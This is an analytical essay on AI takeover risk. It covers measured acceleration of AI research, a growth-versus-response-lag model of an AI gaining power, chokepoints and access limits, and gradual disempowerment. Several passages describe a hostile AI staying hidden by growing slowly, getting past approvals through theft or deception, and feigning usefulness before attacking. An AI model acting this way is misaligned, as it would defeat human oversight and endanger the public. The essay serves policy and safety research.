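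An AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming equally good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think the near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, with the greatest gains in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because it would probably make the AI better at hacking. It would do less to improve the AI's ability to run a war or predict what a president will do.

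If the software loop stalls, slower loops could continue. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe one in which AI also designs better chips and another in which it also builds the factories that make them. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, but expect an explosion that includes factories to spread power across many. The slower loops would give institutions more time and more places to intervene, since companies in several countries would have to supply the chips and machines.

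### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies have the best data on whether AI is speeding up their research, and they have begun to publish some of it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It added that AI could not yet, and might never, design its own successor without people. The amount of code is a weak measure of progress because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody needs.

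OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often its agents completed research tasks successfully.

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rates at least doubled in seven months, but they still failed more than half the time, and people remained central to the research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important new evidence, because its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential data and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute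 did not cause this.

According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was unsure of the figure. By that estimate, AI accounted for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9. Progress without AI would have run at about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI made it about 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast.

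That is far less than the roughly 12-fold productivity gain that staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported for themselves in informal polls and interviews. Part of the difference is timing, since the 1.9 covers a whole year and the 12 covers only the newest model. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But some of the gap probably comes from the limits described above, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run.

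METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the following year. It also found that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. These findings are consistent if shortages of chips and human judgement reduce the benefit of AI but don't stop that benefit from growing.

The staff reports also suggest that the 9% estimate may already be out of date. The 12-fold figure is about twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If we take both reports at face value, the gain per point exceeds the 15% threshold as long as the newer model is less than

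ln 2 / 0.154 ≈ 4.5 points

better than Mythos 5. That is possible, but informal polls can't settle it, and a worker's productivity is not the same as a company's total research effort.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The findings also cover only one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration in overall capabilities, rather than in scores on one index.

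Some people already expect a very fast takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her estimate depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. If Anthropic's progress stays at 1.9 times the old rate for three years, it will make 5.7 years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rate rises by another factor of 1.9 each year, it will make

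1.9 + 1.9² + 1.9³ ≈ 12.4

years' worth. One year of data can't tell us which is closer.

Still, the evidence for a strong loop has grown. In August 2025, METR's surveys found that experts gave a median chance of only 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra chips, is a different measure from the ECI, but a near-doubling at one leading company by late 2026 makes a tripling by 2029 look much more plausible. AI research will probably keep getting faster for at least the next year, but it is very uncertain whether it will become self-sustaining.

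### Growth and response lag

Faster self-improvement matters to institutions mainly if it helps an AI gain power faster than they can respond. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this race depends on the response lag. Suppose an AI starts with 0.01% of the world's power, its share doubles every d, and institutions do nothing effective until a lag L has passed. Its share is then

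share = 0.01% × 2^(L/d)

If the share doubles every four months and the lag is one year, the share doubles three times and reaches 0.08%. If it doubles every week and the lag is twelve weeks, it reaches about 41%.

| Doubling time | After a 12-week lag | After a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0.012% | 0.021% |
| 4 months | 0.016% | 0.08% |
| 4 weeks | 0.08% | 82% |
| 1 week | 41% | Beyond the model's range |

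Only the ratio of an institution's lag to the AI's doubling time matters, so halving the lag does as much good as making the doubling time twice as long.

Which row of the table applies depends largely on where the AI gets its power. Binder's fastest estimate for a fully automated economy is a doubling time of about 11 months, so an AI that relied on factories would be near the top of the table. To double its power every week, it would have to take over things that already exist, such as computers, money and weapons, or get officials to obey it. OpenAI needed nine days to trace its own models' attack. That delay would be harmless if the AI's power doubled every 11 months, but at the weekly rate its power would more than double in that time.

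The formula has no upper limit, so it fails when the share gets large. With weekly doubling, it gives an impossible 164% after 14 weeks. Growth slows as less is left to take, and the remaining targets are probably the best defended. One way to allow for this is to double the odds, p/(1 − p), each week instead of the share p. The AI then has about 29% after 12 weeks instead of 41%, and 62% after 14.

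It also assumes that nobody resists until the lag is over. In practice, banks would freeze accounts and companies would disconnect machines long before governments agreed on a plan. If such measures lengthened the doubling time from one week to two after the sixth week, the AI would have

0.01% × 2⁶ × 2³ ≈ 5%

after twelve weeks instead of 41%. Even weak resistance is valuable if it starts early.

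Self-improvement, however, could speed up takeoff by shortening the doubling time. An AI whose share of the world's power doubled every four months would need about four years to reach half. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would need only about two and a half years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart during the first year, after which the AI's share would be 0.08% in the first case and about 0.1% in the second.

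Power also takes several forms, which can grow unevenly. An AI might make no progress for months at a chokepoint, then gain a great deal in a day when someone gives it a password or a command. The lag also depends on the AI's behaviour, because growing quickly makes it easier to notice, so it may have to grow slowly to stay hidden.

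## What the limits mean for keeping control

An AI that has to grow slowly to stay hidden gives people more time to find it. The extra time helps only while the limits holding the AI back stay in place, and some will last much longer than others.

| Kind of limit | Examples | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Chaos, the speed of light, the time cells take to grow | Nothing, though an AI may find a way round it |
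| Access | Passwords, laboratories, secret designs, required approvals | Theft, deception or a decision to grant access |
| Need for people | Power stations that need staff, armies that need soldiers | Automation |

Natural limits are the most reliable, but Genewein and colleagues note that they may lie well above anything a practical system reaches. Governments can't strengthen these limits, although they can design institutions that use them, for example by requiring someone to travel to a site before a dangerous machine will start. The time experiments take is only partly a natural limit, because better instruments could shorten many tests.

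People can strengthen the limits on an AI's access today, but they can also grant it more access. AI's dependence on people is a strong protection now, but it may not last. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people.

### What chokepoints achieved in Luuk's simulations

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* simulates how much a limit on access could achieve if it held. Luuk added ten chokepoints at the steps that the largest number of later discoveries depended on. Passing one took 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time taken to make all the available gains.

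| Setting | Regular researcher | Superintelligent researcher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no chokepoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, ten chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, ten chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital setting, the superintelligent researcher took 4.9 times as long as before, while the regular one took 1.6 times as long. The regular researcher already spent most of its time on useless hypotheses, so a similar delay increased its total time by a smaller proportion. The superintelligent one also put off the expensive steps, so it finished the cheap ones quickly and then had little to do but wait for approvals.

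In absolute terms, the chokepoints delayed the regular researcher more, by about 56 units of time compared with 41 for the AI. Institutions facing a hostile AI would benefit from the 41-unit delay only if they used it to notice the AI and respond. The AI's smaller speed-up would not protect them by itself.

Luuk assumes that no amount of intelligence can bypass an approval, and the results depend heavily on this. If the superintelligent researcher could avoid nine-tenths of the delay while the regular one still waited for every approval, its time would be about 10.5 + 4.1 = 14.6 units. It would then be

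146 / 14.6 = 10

times as fast as the regular researcher, a bigger lead than it had without any chokepoints. Approvals that slow only law-abiding people could therefore leave institutions worse off.

Luuk argues that even if a superintelligence can find a flaw in every complex system, it would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on the system. He accepts that his measures can't stop an AI that gets past them and acts at once, as it might with automated financial transfers. Since AI models have already broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, it would be unwise to rely on an approval that exists only in software. Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring physical keys or several people's consent for the most dangerous actions.

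### Restricting access and knowledge

Luuk's wider proposal is to restrict what an AI can do and what it knows, and to worry less about how intelligent it is. He summarises the reasoning in a formula:

competence = IKC + KC + C

I, K and C stand for intelligence, knowledge and control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The terms represent new discoveries, the use of existing know-how, and the direct use of power by someone who may understand very little. An AI with the maximum of all three would score 3. Cutting its intelligence to 0.1 lowers the score to 2.1, cutting its knowledge to 0.1 lowers it to 1.2, and cutting its control to 0.1 lowers it to 0.3.

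The formula is a clear way to state the proposal, but it isn't evidence for it, because Luuk put control into every term. He describes it as an accounting device, not a measured law. In his simulations, limiting intelligence caused more delay than the chokepoints did. Replacing the superintelligent researcher with the regular one in the digital setting added about 80 units of time, and the chokepoints added 41. Luuk answers that nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence quickly enough in a fast takeoff, and that in a slow one there would be time for limits on access and knowledge to work. A developer could still decide not to build the more intelligent system, though a rival might then build it.

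The evidence for restricting knowledge is weaker. The superintelligent researcher finished sooner when it started with 10% of the knowledge in the digital setting (10.5 units) than when it started with 70% in an easier setting (13.1 units). The two settings differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that starting with less knowledge helps. Luuk also reports a fairer comparison in which less knowledge slowed the researchers down, but he doesn't give the figures. Secrecy can probably protect the layout of a particular power grid, but it can do little about knowledge already in textbooks.

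A more practical objection is that AI needs access and knowledge to be useful. Luuk argues against limiting intelligence partly because it would make an AI less useful, but so would preventing it from reading the biological literature or operating the laboratory. He acknowledges that commercial pressure works against his own measures too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that companies using AI may cut back on restrictions that are expensive or slow to develop.

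*The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends giving an AI only the access and permissions its task requires, and refusing some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. But it predicts that economic and strategic pressure will widen access until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has or could get enough access to cause a catastrophe if something went wrong. Even an AI with good aims could then cause one by malfunctioning. The playbook therefore recommends maintaining emergency plans and monitoring indefinitely, which would be difficult for institutions that gain money or military strength each time they relax a rule.

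### Handing over authority

If the people in charge of a chokepoint gave away their authority, an AI would not have to get past it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control this way without any AI planning it.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters even more that these systems can't work without people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people as both workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

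AI could remove that need. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and armies would face similar pressure. Governments funded by taxes from AI companies might then resemble states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive media, AI would also pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

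Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another can shift the problem from one to the other. Suppose a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income. People would no longer need employers, but they would depend completely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. In the milder outcome, people would be rich but have little say over the future. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

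*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how an official can keep the right to refuse an AI's advice and still lose the practical ability to do so. It compares such officials to the emperors of Ming China, who approved decisions that others had drafted. An official who overrides the AI and gets it wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows bad advice can blame the system. For example, take an official who has two options and would bear only a fifth of the blame for following bad advice. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, overriding it is safer for the official's career only when

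1 − p < 0.2p, or p > 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83

The official would follow advice that was 80% likely to be wrong. Changing who gets the blame would help, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people who stop making decisions eventually lose the ability to challenge them.

Delegation does not always lead to a takeover because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. On their account, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost real influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A hostile AI could still exploit delegation, since it might gain more by being useful for ten years than by attacking.

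### Who would lose control

The blog post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts much of this but doubts that it would disempower everyone. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and computers, and AI could invest the income for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax them. A few powerful countries and AI companies would have only dozens of leaders between them, and truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders if they were about to lose control. The author therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers didn't intend. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

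This is a good reply to the claim that competition alone would disempower everyone. It is less reassuring for most people, who don't run a country or own much capital. It also assumes that AI advisers tell the truth, which people facing a deceptive AI couldn't count on. Ownership may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

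The post also raises the question of why handing decisions to AI should be bad if the AI makes better ones. A well-aligned AI might serve people's interests better than selfish or incompetent officials do, and refusing its help could be a serious mistake, so delegation is not necessarily a loss. But people could discover after the handover that they were wrong about the AI's aims, so it matters a great deal whether they could take their authority back.

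Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse and the public hardly reacts. But people have fought disruptive technology before, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Skilled professionals whose jobs are at risk from AI may be better at organising than those workers were, and film and television writers have already gone on strike over its use. Jedlička also expects America, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds, so people are unlikely to gradually lose control at the same pace everywhere.

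Some resistance seems very likely, but its chances of success depend on timing. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect even though their employers still needed workers. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, so it would achieve little once AI could do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated police and surveillance to make protest less effective. Conflict between supporters and opponents of AI could also help a hostile AI by dividing people who might otherwise resist it together.

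### Policies and what they assume

These views lead to different policies, and each policy relies on the AI having a particular weakness.

| Policy | Assumed limit on the AI | How the policy could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening infrastructure | It can't do great harm without access that people control | Owners grant the access because it pays |
| Keeping people in essential roles | It needs people's cooperation and can't force or trick enough of them | Rivals automate and pull ahead |
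| Early warning | It gains power slowly and visibly | It hides, or moves faster than people can react |
| International limits on development | Nobody can build it without chips and experts that governments can monitor | Some states refuse to join, or cheat |

Hardening makes sense on almost any view, because it also protects against criminals and hostile states. It helps least against gradual disempowerment, because security barriers don't stop an AI that people have already given access.

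To keep people in essential roles, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI can own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them. People could also end up holding these roles in name only, since an official who approves every recommendation satisfies the law without limiting the AI. The roles would protect people better if those holding them had the time, skill and authority to refuse recommendations.

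Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for early signs of disempowerment by measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. If disempowerment is as gradual as they fear, these figures could give years of warning. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* favors leaving most of the work until such signs appear, when people will understand the problem better and have AI to help. That advice is reasonable only if people can still reverse course once the signs are clear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces the changes may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority.

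International limits are the natural choice for anyone who expects a superintelligence to get past every other barrier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting progress towards superintelligence while keeping today's safe uses of AI. Countries would cap the computing used for training, track AI chips and ban some research. The researchers admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

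A cap on computing would not be enough by itself, because *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that better data and algorithms would still bring progress. If algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a task to about a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years a developer could do the same work with

(1/3)³ = 1/27

of the computing. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into algorithms as well. Restricting research is probably easier now, while few people can advance the field and they need many chips to test their ideas. It would get harder if AI could do the research itself.

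An agreement among the main competitors would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of adopting the other policies. If only one country kept people in essential roles, it might fall behind, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies would then be the ones whose citizens had the least power. Voters and workers have the most influence over such decisions while governments and employers still need them, so laws to protect human roles would be easier to pass before automation is widespread.
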